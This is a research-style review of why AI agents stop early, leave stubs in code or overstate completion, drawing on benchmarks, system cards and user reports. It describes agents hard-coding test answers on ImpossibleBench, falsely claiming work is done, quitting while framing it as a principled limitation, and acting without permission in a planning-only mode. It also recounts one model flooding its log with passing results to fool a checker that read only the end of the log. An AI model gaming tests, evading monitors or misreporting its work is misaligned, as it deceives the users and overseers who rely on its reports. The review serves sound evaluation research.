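The limit on each run probably accounts for much of the gap between the two long benchmarks. Agents in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench ran for an average of 88.9 minutes with a limit of 90, so most ran out of time before deciding whether to stop. An agent that would have given up after two hours appears in the data as a timeout. In SkillHorizon, the limit applied to tool calls and grew with the task. Only 6% of failed runs reached it, so nearly every agent that failed had time to quit.

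A low rate of early exits under a tight time limit is therefore weak evidence that agents persist. With more time, some of the 518 runs that timed out would presumably have passed and others would have ended in early exits, but the traces do not show which.

Task length also affects how often agents stop early. Wang and colleagues' scripted scenarios are short, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, while the largest SkillHorizon tasks take thousands of operations. An agent on a two-step task has few chances to stop early, and the remaining step usually takes little work. Within SkillHorizon, the share of failures with an obvious early stop rose more than twentyfold from the smallest tasks to the largest, so short scenarios are unlikely to give similar figures.

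The share of early stops also depends on whether it is calculated from failures or from all runs. In SkillHorizon, early stops make up 54.0% of measured failures but 36.3% of all runs at 1M tokens. At 64K tokens, where most runs succeed, they make up 2.4% of measured failures and 0.5% of all runs. Their share of all runs rises from 64K to 1M tokens because agents fail more often and a larger share of those failures are early stops. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, almost all runs fail, so the two shares are close: the 124 early exits are 19% of the listed failures and about 18% of all runs by the 15 models that the breakdown probably covers.

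Agents ended 49% of all SkillHorizon runs themselves without succeeding, compared with about 18% of all *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* runs. Both figures count these runs regardless of how much the agent had achieved, but the benchmarks used different tasks, limits and models. Neither benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's models.

The harness also affects how runs end. When Wang and colleagues changed the rule so that any message without a tool call returned control to the user, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model sent a message when it should have called a tool. Even so, this set-up completed 13.0 percentage points more tasks than the one that relied on stage tags. The two set-ups also gave the model different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference. SkillHorizon's confirmation step prevents most accidental endings, but its results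 also depend on the harness, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on a sample of the same finance tasks in a different harness.

### Mistaken belief or giving up

An agent that stops early may think it has finished, or it may know that it hasn't and stop anyway. The best available clue to which of these happened is what the agent could see when it stopped.

SkillHorizon's documentation tasks list every page the agent must publish, and its tools show which ones are ready. The instructions tell the agent to compare the goal with its results before it submits. An agent that stopped at 11 of 81 pages therefore had plenty of evidence that the job was unfinished, and the harness had not removed any of it from the agent's context. It is much more plausible that this agent gave up, or decided that a partial delivery would do, than that it believed it was done.

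The agent may also have been open about leaving work unfinished. SkillHorizon's instructions allow an agent to end a task "whether complete or incomplete", and ask it to state accurately what remains and why it is stopping. An agent could read this as permission to hand in part of the work. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the agent admitted in its final answer that work was missing, so the 54.0% could be any mixture of false finishes and open abandonment. Someone with the traces could find out by comparing each final message with the state of the business records.

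Agents also left individual goals unfinished within a run. Liu and colleagues tracked whether agents eventually got goals accepted after they failed a first check. On average, agents did so for 88.7% of these goals in the smallest tasks and 74.1% in the largest. The share they never resubmitted rose from 5.4% to 10.1%. In these cases the agent had received a tool message that the goal had failed. Some agents may have meant to return to the goal and lost track of it, which is neither a mistaken belief nor a decision to give up.

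Most of the score in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* comes from hidden checks. The visible checks test little more than file formats and a few simple examples, while the hidden ones use harder inputs, with renamed fields, missing values or added noise. This makes it easier for an agent to stop early by honest mistake, since it may reasonably think it has finished once it has fixed everything it can see.

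Because the visible checks carry little weight, an agent could pass all of them, believe it was done and still exit with a score near 0.1. This makes it hard to infer why an agent stopped from its score at exit, as Li and colleagues do when they treat a high score as a false finish and a low one as abandonment. Kimi K2.6's low average might reflect giving up, poor checking or both. The 14 high-scoring runs also only weakly support Li and colleagues' claim that agents "systematically overestimate completion".

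Asking agents about their progress doesn't give a reliable answer either. Wang and colleagues had models on the telephone-support tasks tag each message to the customer with the stage the task had reached, and worked out the true stage by replaying the conversation in the simulated environment. Four models usually ignored the instruction. Of the others, five were least accurate in the middle of a task. Of their wrong but correctly formatted tags there, 82% to 90% named a stage the task had already passed, and only 10% to 18% marked the task as complete. GPT-6 Astra always named the right stage in the middle of a task, once the researchers had allowed for a formatting quirk, but tagged only 48.1% of completed tasks as complete. These models underestimated their progress more often than they overestimated it.

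If agents stopped early mainly because they overestimated their progress, we would expect their tags to overstate it more often. However, the support tasks are much shorter than those in the long benchmarks, and a model's tags may not reflect why it stops. One GPT-5.5 run succeeded even though the model reported in both of its tags during the work that it had not yet changed anything.

The meaning of "complete" in a model's reports can also vary. In a scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed for the last step and assigned that step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. These reports may have referred only to the model's own part of the task. Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

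The traces indicate whether an early stop was an honest mistake about completion only in extreme cases. An agent that stops with a list of 70 unpublished pages in view is unlikely to have made such a mistake, but it is a very likely explanation when an agent stops just short of a hidden pass mark. Most early stops fall between these cases. Comparing agents' final messages with their results would help to classify them, but neither benchmark has published that comparison.

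### Why traces cannot reveal the training incentive

The benchmarks' scoring gives agents little reason to stop early. SkillHorizon does not count partial work as a success, and it does not penalize tool calls within the allowance. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gives partial credit but does not penalize time spent, so an agent gains by stopping only if further work might damage what it has already done. The developers also hadn't trained these agents on the benchmark runs, so something other than the benchmarks' scoring led the agents to stop.

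A length penalty in training is one possible source of early quitting. As the stopping rule shows, such a penalty can make quitting the better choice when success is unlikely. The SkillHorizon results are consistent with this, since Gemini quit the most and succeeded on only 8.1% of the largest tasks, while Grok 4.6 succeeded on 52.4%. But quitting also causes failure. An agent that stops after 4% of its allowance will have a low success rate even if it could have finished the tasks, so that rate isn't evidence that the tasks were hopeless.

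Applying the stopping rule requires knowing how likely the agent would have been to succeed if it had continued, which a trace that ends early doesn't show. Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They took runs that had failed some check by the time they had made as many calls as the rule-based program, and compared their results at that point with their results at the full allowance. The extra calls raised the success rate from 13.6% to 70.8% on the smallest tasks, and from 5.3% to 27.4% on the largest. Extra calls thus seem to help less on large tasks, but early stopping may explain part of the difference, because the comparison includes runs in which the agent had already stopped and so could not improve.

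Other explanations would produce much the same traces, in which an agent submits its answer with work unfinished and calls remaining. A model trained on short examples might stop after its usual number of steps regardless of the task's size, which would fit Gemini's nearly constant number of calls. Training with a lenient grader and a small length penalty could teach a model to submit partial work. A model might also lose track of its progress in a long history without any of these influences.

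Within each benchmark, the models worked on the same tasks, and nearly all of them used the same harness, yet they stopped at very different points. Part of the cause must therefore lie in the models or in the settings used to run them. This suggests that training, in the broad sense, plays a role, but it does not show which stage is responsible, because both benchmarks tested finished models and did not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

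## Code audits: placeholders and simplified versions in place of hard parts

A coding agent can leave a stub for one difficult function, finish everything else, and appear to end normally. A trace shows where the agent stopped, but to find the stub, someone has to read the code or run tests that cover the missing function.

### What stubs look like

Suppose that a company asks an agent for a program to plan its delivery rounds. The agent could leave out the hard part of each function in a different way:

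```python
def notify_driver(route):
    pass

def add_tolls(cost, route):
    # TODO: look up toll charges
    return cost

def load_orders(date):
    return [{"id": 1, "stop": "Mill Lane"}, {"id": 2, "stop": "High Street"}]

def travel_time(a, b):
    try:
        return map_service.minutes(a, b)
    except Exception:
        return 0

def best_route(stops):
    return sorted(stops, key=distance_from_depot)

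def export(route, file_type):
    if file_type != "pdf":
        raise ValueError("Only PDF is supported")
    write_pdf(route)
```

All six could pass a test that looks reasonable.

| Function | Form | What the task required | A visible test that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notify_driver` | Empty function | Send the driver a message | Calls the function and checks that nothing crashes |
| `add_tolls` | TODO comment | Add toll charges to the cost | Uses a route without tolls |
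| `load_orders` | Mocked data | Read the day's orders from a database | Checks that each order has an ID and a stop |
| `travel_time` | Silent fallback | Get real travel times | Runs offline and checks that the answer is a number |
| `best_route` | Simplified algorithm | Find the quickest order of stops | Puts every stop on one straight road |
| `export` | Reduced scope | Write PDFs and spreadsheets | Writes a PDF |

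Empty functions and TODO comments are the easiest shortcuts to find because an auditor can search for them. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels an agent's work incomplete if the agent leaves a required function non-functional or trivial. The signs include an error message that contains "not implemented" or "placeholder", and a return statement next to a comment that defers the work. A function that returns a constant counts only if it also has placeholder wording, since a constant may be the intended answer.

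Under this rule, `notify_driver` and `add_tolls` would probably count as incomplete. The other four probably wouldn't, because the list in `load_orders` is a constant with no comment and the last three functions contain code that works in some cases. Code with few marked placeholders can therefore still lack a lot of functionality. To find the unmarked gaps, an auditor has to compare the code with the requirements or run tests that the agent hasn't seen.

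Silent fallbacks are arguably the worst of the six for a user, because the program keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test of whether a model will tolerate one. The model has to analyse data in which a few measurements are broken, using either code supplied with the task or code it writes itself. The supplied code might count a broken measurement as zero, which would distort an average. Models that failed usually noticed the problem and reported the resulting number anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model that never did so. Anthropic calls the tests in this group relatively simple "toy" evaluations, and this one mostly measures whether a model reports bad numbers, not how often it writes fallbacks of its own.

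### Elided code in GPT-4 Turbo

Complaints about placeholders predate most of today's coding agents. In 2023 and 2024 they centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which often wrote comments in place of code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark for this habit, which it calls "laziness". The benchmark comes from Aider, an open-source tool that lets a language model edit a programmer's files. In its 89 tasks, the model had to reorganise existing Python code. The tasks were chosen because they tended to draw out comments like "…include original method body…".

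With Aider's existing edit format, the model scored 20% and wrote lazy comments on 12 tasks. It therefore failed about 71 tasks, at least 59 of them without writing a lazy comment. Aider then had the model write its edits as unified diffs, a standard format that lists the lines to remove and add. Aider reported that this made the model three times less lazy, which would mean lazy comments on about four tasks.

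The new format did not change the model or its training, so the habit must have depended heavily on the required edit format. One possible reason is that diffs are normally input for a program, so a model writing one may be less likely to abbreviate the way people do when they explain code to each other.

The code that GPT-4 Turbo left out wasn't the hard part of the job, either. In a reorganisation task, the method body already exists and the model only has to copy it, so leaving it out saves tokens but avoids no difficulty. A penalty on length during training would explain this, but pretraining explains it about equally well, because programmers who post code online often write "rest of the function unchanged" to spare their readers. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it tested only finished models.

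Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the January 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo did worse on the same laziness benchmark than earlier versions. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found that the April release was much more prone to lazy coding than the earlier preview models.

Modern harnesses usually give agents file-editing tools, so an agent can change three lines without retyping the other three hundred and has much less reason to skip over code. Recent studies mostly describe a different problem, in which the agent writes code that looks complete but lacks some of the required behaviour.

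### How often recent agents leave functionality out

*WideSWE* (2026) gives agents tasks that require coordinated changes in several code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, completed 42.50% of the tasks but solved at least one of the required repositories in 83.33%. So in about 41% of tasks, it solved some but not all of the required repositories. Agents rarely broke behaviour covered by the repositories' existing tests, so running only those tests would often reveal nothing wrong.

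An agent's own tests may not catch missing behaviour. *WideSWE* describes one failure in which the agent's changes and the tests it added relied on the same wrong assumption, so the tests passed even though the required behaviour was missing.

*WideSWE* also sorted failures by what the agent had understood. In 52.34% of its failures, an agent running Google's Gemini identified the necessary work but did not deliver all the changes. In another 37.38%, it had not worked out the full scope of the task. The first group more closely resembles stubbing or abandonment, because the agent knew about the work it left undone. But *WideSWE* states that its results do not explain why agents leave work incomplete. Some agents in this group also fell short after many calls to the model, which would be unexpected if they were trying to stop early.

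When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in a different harness, Claude Code, its average number of requests per task rose from 86.7 to 134.8, but its success rate fell to 32.50%.

Another way to find missing work is to compare agents' reports with what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified claims in agents' reports that did not match their work. Of roughly 339 such claims, 235 overstated the task's success, including 110 that overstated how complete the work was, the largest group. In a further 71, the agent promised some behaviour under a condition that its code did not handle. These figures cover only unfaithful claims, so they don't show how often agents make them.

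Individual cases show how missing work gets past a test. One agent changing a database had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Its two tests of this passed, and it reported that all tasks were complete, but the code returned before creating the indexes if a table's key already combined several columns. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different branch from the one the requested change tracked. A third updated a form, got the program to build, and announced that all changes were in place, although the form didn't cover the workflow in question.

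These agents did a lot of real work, and none of the three examples involves an obvious placeholder. The early return in the database example has the same effect as a reduced-scope stub, but it could easily be an ordinary bug. Without more evidence, an auditor can't tell whether the agent deliberately skipped a case or overlooked it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, contains a case with the same ambiguity. A developer asked an agent to verify a piece of work item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked from end to end. When the developer next tried to use it, it failed because the database lacked a required column. The study records the cause as impossible to determine.

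### Innocent explanations

Programmers often build a large program by writing every function as a stub, checking that the pieces fit together, and then filling them in. An agent that works this way and runs out of time will leave stubs behind without having decided to skip anything. Some systems even rely on unfinished functions. *A-JIT* (2026) describes one that lets a developer run an incomplete program. When the program calls an unfinished function, a language model supplies an output for that input. Once the system has collected enough example inputs and outputs, it uses them to write the real function.

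A stub can also remain because of a fault outside the model. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a test of small models on practical coding work, a request to implement twelve adapters stopped after about 120 seconds because the service was unavailable. The model produced no code, so the stub was unchanged. Someone who looked only at the files might have blamed the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* does not treat the episode as evidence that the model couldn't do the task.

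Unclear requirements make missing functionality harder to define. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents that build software for clients whose initial requirements are incomplete. It prompts the coding agent to choose something reasonable where the requirements leave something out, and not to invent extra mandatory rules. An agent that follows these instructions may well build a simpler version than the client wanted, and an auditor who knows everything the client wanted would mark the difference as missing. The 37.38% of Gemini failures with an incomplete understanding of the scope may include honest misreadings of this kind.

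Lack of skill is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. An agent that can't find the quickest route might write the sorting version of `best_route` because that is the best it can do. If it says so, the user gets something useful and knows what is missing. Otherwise the result looks like a shortcut, even though a more skilled agent with the same incentives might have written the full version. One test is to give the agent the missing function as a separate task. If it usually succeeds, lack of skill is a poor explanation for the stub.

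Users need to know when work is unfinished, whatever the cause. *SWE-Clar*'s prompt includes a warning that passing the public checks does not establish that the work is complete, and an instruction to identify anything unfinished honestly. Anthropic measured disclosure by giving models records of coding sessions that had gone partly wrong, with failing tests, requested features left unimplemented, or design decisions that nobody had approved. It then asked the models to summarize the work, without mentioning any problems in the request. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to raise the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and generally more capable model.

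The improvement is large, but the sessions were short. Opus 4.8 also had not produced them, and a model may find it easier to admit to stubs it did not write. The figures also combine missing features with other problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that some of the card's reassurances go beyond its evidence, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models. Better disclosure would make stubs less harmful but might not reduce their number.

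### Tasks that an honest agent would not finish

An agent that stops and says it can't continue may be giving up too soon. Researchers can rule this out by making the task impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Each version has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real code repositories.

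The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that followed these instructions failed the tests, so any pass counted as cheating and the best possible score was 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

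On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, cheating rates depended strongly on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time with looser instructions that did not include looking for flawed tests. With the strictest wording, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Wording mattered much less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 50% to 55%.

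The harness initially gave agents no good way to follow the instruction to stop, because an agent whose submission failed received the test results and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit the text `flag_for_human_intervention`, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

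For the two OpenAI models, most of the cheating disappeared once they had an explicit way to give up. If these models had learned only to make tests pass, they should not have used an exit that left the tests failing. But the researchers added an instruction along with the exit, which may have made the models more likely to consider that the task could be faulty. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the exit from that of the instruction. The exit also lowered scores slightly on the original, solvable tasks, perhaps because agents sometimes used it when they should have kept working.

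*ImpossibleBench* does not measure how often agents write stubs. An agent that leaves a placeholder and fails the tests gets the same score as one that stops and explains the contradiction, so an agent with a low cheating rate could still leave many stubs without saying so. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed on the unmodified code, so an agent cannot pass by leaving the code unchanged.

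Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. They suggest that on hard tasks an agent may need more time to understand the code, even to find a shortcut. If agents use stubs to avoid difficulty, we would expect the opposite pattern, with stubs more common on harder tasks.

Anthropic uses a similar idea to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. It alters an ordinary task so that the intended path is impossible, for example by asking the agent to tag a GitHub issue that does not exist. The agent should report the problem and wait for instructions. An overeager agent might create a new issue and tag that one without telling the user, much as a coding agent might invent data it could not find. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way less often than any previous Claude model, whether the system prompt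 encouraged or discouraged it.

Anthropic had used impossible tasks before, in the "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" evaluation in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic (2025) later corrected the published numbers. The company has given the computer-use test less prominence since Opus 4.8, as its 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no separate section on it.

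The Fable 5.1 card describes a related problem in training. Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and this kind of cheating spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. In this case, the reward taught the model to work around an obstacle when it should have stopped, rather than to quit early or leave a stub.

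### Stubs and classical exploits

A stub lets an agent finish a run without doing the hard part, so it is closer to the sorting program that always returned an empty list than to the agent that died to end its episode. It succeeds if the grader doesn't detect the gap, however long the agent works afterwards.

Suppose an agent has finished everything except one function, and the rest of its work has an 80% chance of passing the tests. Trying to write the function carries a 5% risk of breaking something that already works. If the tests do not cover the function, a stub passes with probability 0.8 and a real attempt with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the stub scores better even without a length penalty. If the tests do cover the function and the agent has an even chance of getting it right, the stub fails and the attempt passes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.38. Test coverage therefore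 determines which choice scores better, even though the function is equally hard in both cases.

The first of the three tests, whether the score favours the behaviour, therefore depends mainly on how much of the task the grader checks. The index and form cases show that agents' unfinished work can pass the checks available to them. At least some training graders probably have similar gaps.

The second test is whether optimisation produced the behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo's comments and ordinary TODOs provide little evidence either way, because both could come from pretraining. Hard-coded test answers are more informative. Some agents in *ImpossibleBench* wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it. Such code makes sense only as a response to the test, so the agent was almost certainly trying to pass, whereas an empty function provides no such evidence.

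Models sometimes reason about graders during training. Anthropic describes an early-training version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, according to the computer's clock. Instead of asking the user, it speculated that the grader's clock might be different and considered how to satisfy the grader. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model, at that stage, put the appearance of success ahead of actual success. A model with that priority has a reason to leave a stub where it expects nobody to look. Anthropic saw no clear instances of similar overt reasoning in the final version.

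This suggests a way to check whether test coverage influences where agents leave stubs. If agents skip work because graders miss it, stubs should be more common in functions that the tests the agents expect do not cover than in equally hard functions that those tests do cover. If stubs come from habit or lack of skill, they should be about equally common in both. Finding more stubs in the uncovered functions would still not satisfy the third test, because an agent could read the visible tests and work out where the gaps are without any training reward having taught it to. Satisfying that test would require changing the grader's coverage during training and counting the stubs again.

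## Reports from developers and users of deployed agents

Several developers and users describe agents stopping too soon during ordinary work, as opposed to the tasks that researchers choose for benchmarks and code audits.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic let its staff and some outside users try early versions, then summarised their comments in the model's system card. One recurring complaint was "excessive hesitation and early stopping". The model often paused during interactive work to ask unnecessary questions, and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic notes that none of the feedback was entirely new, so users had presumably made similar complaints about earlier models.

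The card also contains a claim about whether the model knew it was cutting its work short. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with staff discussions on Slack. Its review describes a prominent pattern in those discussions, "the model stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation", and adds that evidence from the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of the shortcut. If that is right, at least some of these stops were not honest mistakes about whether the work was finished. But the review is one language model's summary of what staff had written about another, and it does not describe the evidence. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, which does not confirm each claim in it.

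Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to answer every question correctly on Anthropic's own test of thoroughness, while Opus 4.7 got 25% wrong. The test uses small, deliberately misleading programs, such as one in which a function silently caps a value passed to it. To say what the value will be, the model has to trace it through several files instead of guessing from the names. Anthropic warns that such short tests are less predictive of long sessions, where it thinks these failures are most likely, so the good score is compatible with the complaints. Similarly, in SkillHorizon, two models never stopped obviously early on the smallest tasks but often did on the largest.

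In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that outside users found that the model did less than they asked, for instance by not fully completing instructions. Anthropic's own staff had nearly the opposite complaint, that the model kept rechecking answers it had already verified.

Anthropic also used language models to summarise about 1.5 million runs from the final phase of Opus 5's training. In some, the model blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task done anyway. In others, it submitted a program without running it. Before one such submission it wrote, "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." The runs were part of reinforcement learning, so a grader presumably scored them, but Anthropic's account does not include the scores. Training could have been rewarding these habits or removing them.

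### Progress reports that end the run

Some early stops come from a mismatch between the model and its harness. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes advice on unattended tasks. ITHome's *Opus 5.5 干一半就开溜？*, a Chinese news report on the guide, gives the example of a developer who leaves an agent to migrate a codebase overnight. In the morning, the developer finds a message saying that three interfaces are done and that the agent will now handle the other two and add tests, but the agent has done nothing since sending it.

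The model had ended its turn with a message and no tool call. Many harnesses take this to mean that the job is finished, as Wang and colleagues found in OpenHands. According to ITHome, the guide tells developers to treat a turn that ends in plain text as a report and never as proof of completion. It lists four ways in which an unattended agent stops midway:

- It writes a long summary and announces the next step, but does not take it.
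- It offers to continue if the user doesn't mind, then waits for a reply.
- It lists decisions for the user to make, although by its own account none of them prevents it from carrying on.
- It stops to summarise because the turn has become long or it has completed a stage.

None of these is a false finish, because the agent's message makes clear that work remains. They aren't quite abandonment either, since the agent seems to expect to continue. ITHome concludes that the model is not being lazy and that the developer's program stopped the run. That is fair for the overnight migration, but less convincing for the third pattern, in which the agent has work it could do and says so, yet hands control back.

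A model might acquire this habit from training largely on conversations. Ending a turn in a conversation doesn't end the episode, because the user can reply "continue". The model would therefore have had little reason to avoid unnecessary pauses, and might have gained from them if people liked being consulted. But in an unattended harness, ending a turn ends the run. This explanation is conjecture, but it also fits the Opus 4.8 complaints, many of which concerned pauses in interactive work.

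ITHome describes two further changes in Opus 5.5 that could make an agent look as though it had quit. The model's progress notes between tool calls now go into its reasoning, which the API hides by default. A program that displays only ordinary text therefore shows nothing during a long task, and users may think the agent has frozen when it is working normally. Developers also can no longer turn reasoning off, and the limit on output length covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a limit set for an older model without reasoning may now cut an answer off halfway.

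### How products keep an agent working

ITHome lists three remedies from the guide: a task list, a separate model that checks the work, and a cap on automatic restarts. In the migration example, a harness that combined all three would work roughly as follows.

1. The agent breaks the job into items, one for each interface and its tests, and ticks them off in a to-do tool or a text file.
2. When the agent ends a turn, the harness looks at the list. If items remain and the agent has not explained what is blocking them, the harness sends a message that names the unfinished items and tells it to continue.
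3. A second, smaller model compares the work with criteria that the developer fixed in advance. If the work falls short, the harness sends the reasons back as the agent's next instruction.
4. If the agent is still stuck after two or three automatic restarts, the harness stops it and asks a person to look.

The guide also supplies text for the agent's instructions. This text rules out the four kinds of pause and states when stopping is right, such as when the agent can't proceed without the user or reaches a resource that someone has deliberately protected.

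Letting the agent explain an obstacle is an important part of this design. In *ImpossibleBench*, two OpenAI models cheated far less when they could flag a faulty task and stop. A harness that only replied "keep going" would put an agent with an impossible task under the same pressure those models faced without that option.

Each part can fail. The agent maintains the task list, so it could mark a stub as complete or leave the hard part off the list. The second model is independent of the agent, but it can only judge what it is shown. In one case found by Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4.8, a checking model read the last 400 kilobytes of the run's record, and whenever it detected signs of failing tests, the harness told Opus 4.8 to keep going. Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced this message and decided that some of the failing tests did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then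 planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough passing results to push the earlier failures out of the part the checker could read, and it carried out this plan.

Of the reports from deployed agents, this is the closest to a termination exploit. The agent tried to end the run instead of doing what the checker asked, and it clearly hadn't stopped by accident or lost track of the task. But it may have been right about the tests, in which case it was evading a faulty checker rather than avoiding work. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. A checker that ran the tests itself, instead of reading the agent's record of them, would have been harder to fool.

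Another approach is to divide the work among many agents. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a round-up of reactions to that model, describes a Claude Code feature called dynamic workflows, which plans a large task, gives parts of it to tens or hundreds of subagents, checks their work, and repeats this until the results agree. Each subagent has a shorter job, which should help if agents mainly stop early on long ones. Theo, a developer quoted in the round-up, said a setting that turns the feature on made the model "way less lazy".

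These remedies are all applied after training, so, like prompt changes, they can't show whether a training reward caused the model to stop early.

### What users report

The most specific complaint in the round-up comes from a user called nsxdavid, who said he had to fight Opus 4.8 to get it to finish a complex task. By default, he said, it did most of the work and then offered to "document the gaps". Disclosing partial delivery is more honest than falsely claiming to have finished, but the user still has to do the missing part or ask again. Another user called the model lazier than Opus 4.7 because its searches and documents were shorter. This is a different complaint, since a short document can be complete.

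Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said that Opus 4.8 catches its own bugs "instead of declaring victory early". The round-up's author thinks it is probably much less lazy than Opus 4.7, and one user found it less likely to seem impatient. These opinions do not necessarily conflict, because a model can check each piece of code more carefully and still leave some pieces out, and because people gave it very different work.

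Others complain that agents do too much. One user in the round-up said that Claude Code wrote files and ran programs without permission while in a planning-only mode. Anthropic found that Opus 5 frequently added unrequested fixes, tests and files when working on coding tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries.

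Other reports describe agents that keep working. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes Sean Heintz, a software developer at the legal technology company Clio, who left Claude Opus 5.5 to work across six code repositories overnight. He said it stayed on task for over 18 hours and that its work needed very little correction. ITHome describes the same model as stopping after a progress report. The difference might be due to the harness, the task, the instructions or luck.

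Complaints like nsxdavid's are good evidence that agents leave work unfinished outside benchmarks and that people lose time because of it. But they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody records the sessions in which an agent finished, and annoyed users have more reason to post. Favourable testimonials from early testers have the opposite selection bias. Anthropic cautions that some of the pilot feedback on both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did not match its attempts to measure the same behaviour.

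These reports also cannot show the cause. A user sees the combined result of a model, a harness, a length limit and a prompt, and "lazy" could describe a fault in any of them. Developers are better placed to find the cause because they can read their models' reasoning during training.

### Fu's account of guessing the grader

Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes what one practitioner saw while training and evaluating large coding agents with reinforcement learning. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. It left edge cases untested and did not meet the real requirement. Agents doing office work behaved similarly. They guessed the user's rough expectations and, after very few steps, handed back something that barely met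 them.

Fu illustrates the self-made test with an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind study. An agent has to write a test and then a program that passes it. It writes a test that checks that the program returns an empty list when given one, and then writes a program that always returns an empty list. The test is correct but covers only one input, so the program passes despite being nearly useless. GenProg's sorting program had the same flaw, but people had written the tests in that case.

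Fu at first took the behaviour for reward hacking, but later rejected that label because the agents did not rewrite the evaluation's tests, hard-code expected answers, make the program exit early or tamper with the reward. In Fu's view, they did just enough to satisfy a grader they had imagined, without exploiting a loophole. Fu uses "reward seeking", a term from OpenAI and Apollo Research, for a model's tendency to form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. A model can do this without cheating, and it can also cheat out of habit without thinking about a grader.

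The distinction is useful for monitoring, because software that looks for tampering would miss these runs. It matters less for a comparison with the classical cases, since GenProg's empty list involved no tampering either. That comparison depends on whether the agent guessed correctly about the grader. If the grader was as shallow as the agent supposed, stopping early earned the reward for less work. A thorough grader would have given the agent a low score, and training should then have discouraged the behaviour.

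An agent that can't tell which kind of grader it faces has to bet on the mixture. Suppose that a quick version of the work passes a shallow grader 90% of the time and never passes a thorough one. Finishing the job properly passes them 95% and 60% of the time, but incurs a length penalty of 0.1. If a share $s$ of the graders are shallow, stopping early is worth $0.9s$ on average, and finishing is worth

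$$0.95s + 0.6(1-s) - 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.35s$$

Stopping early is then the better choice only if more than about 91% of graders are shallow. With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold falls to about 73%, and with no penalty, finishing is always better. Where stopping early is better, an agent could learn to work quickly in general, even on the minority of tasks where a thorough grader or a real user rejects the result.

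Fu does not report the rewards, the share of runs affected or how strict the graders were, so readers cannot tell which side of such a threshold these agents were on. Fu proposes a cause but acknowledges that the actual cause is still unclear. The reasoning shows that the agents had a grader in mind, but a model's stated reasons do not always drive its behaviour.

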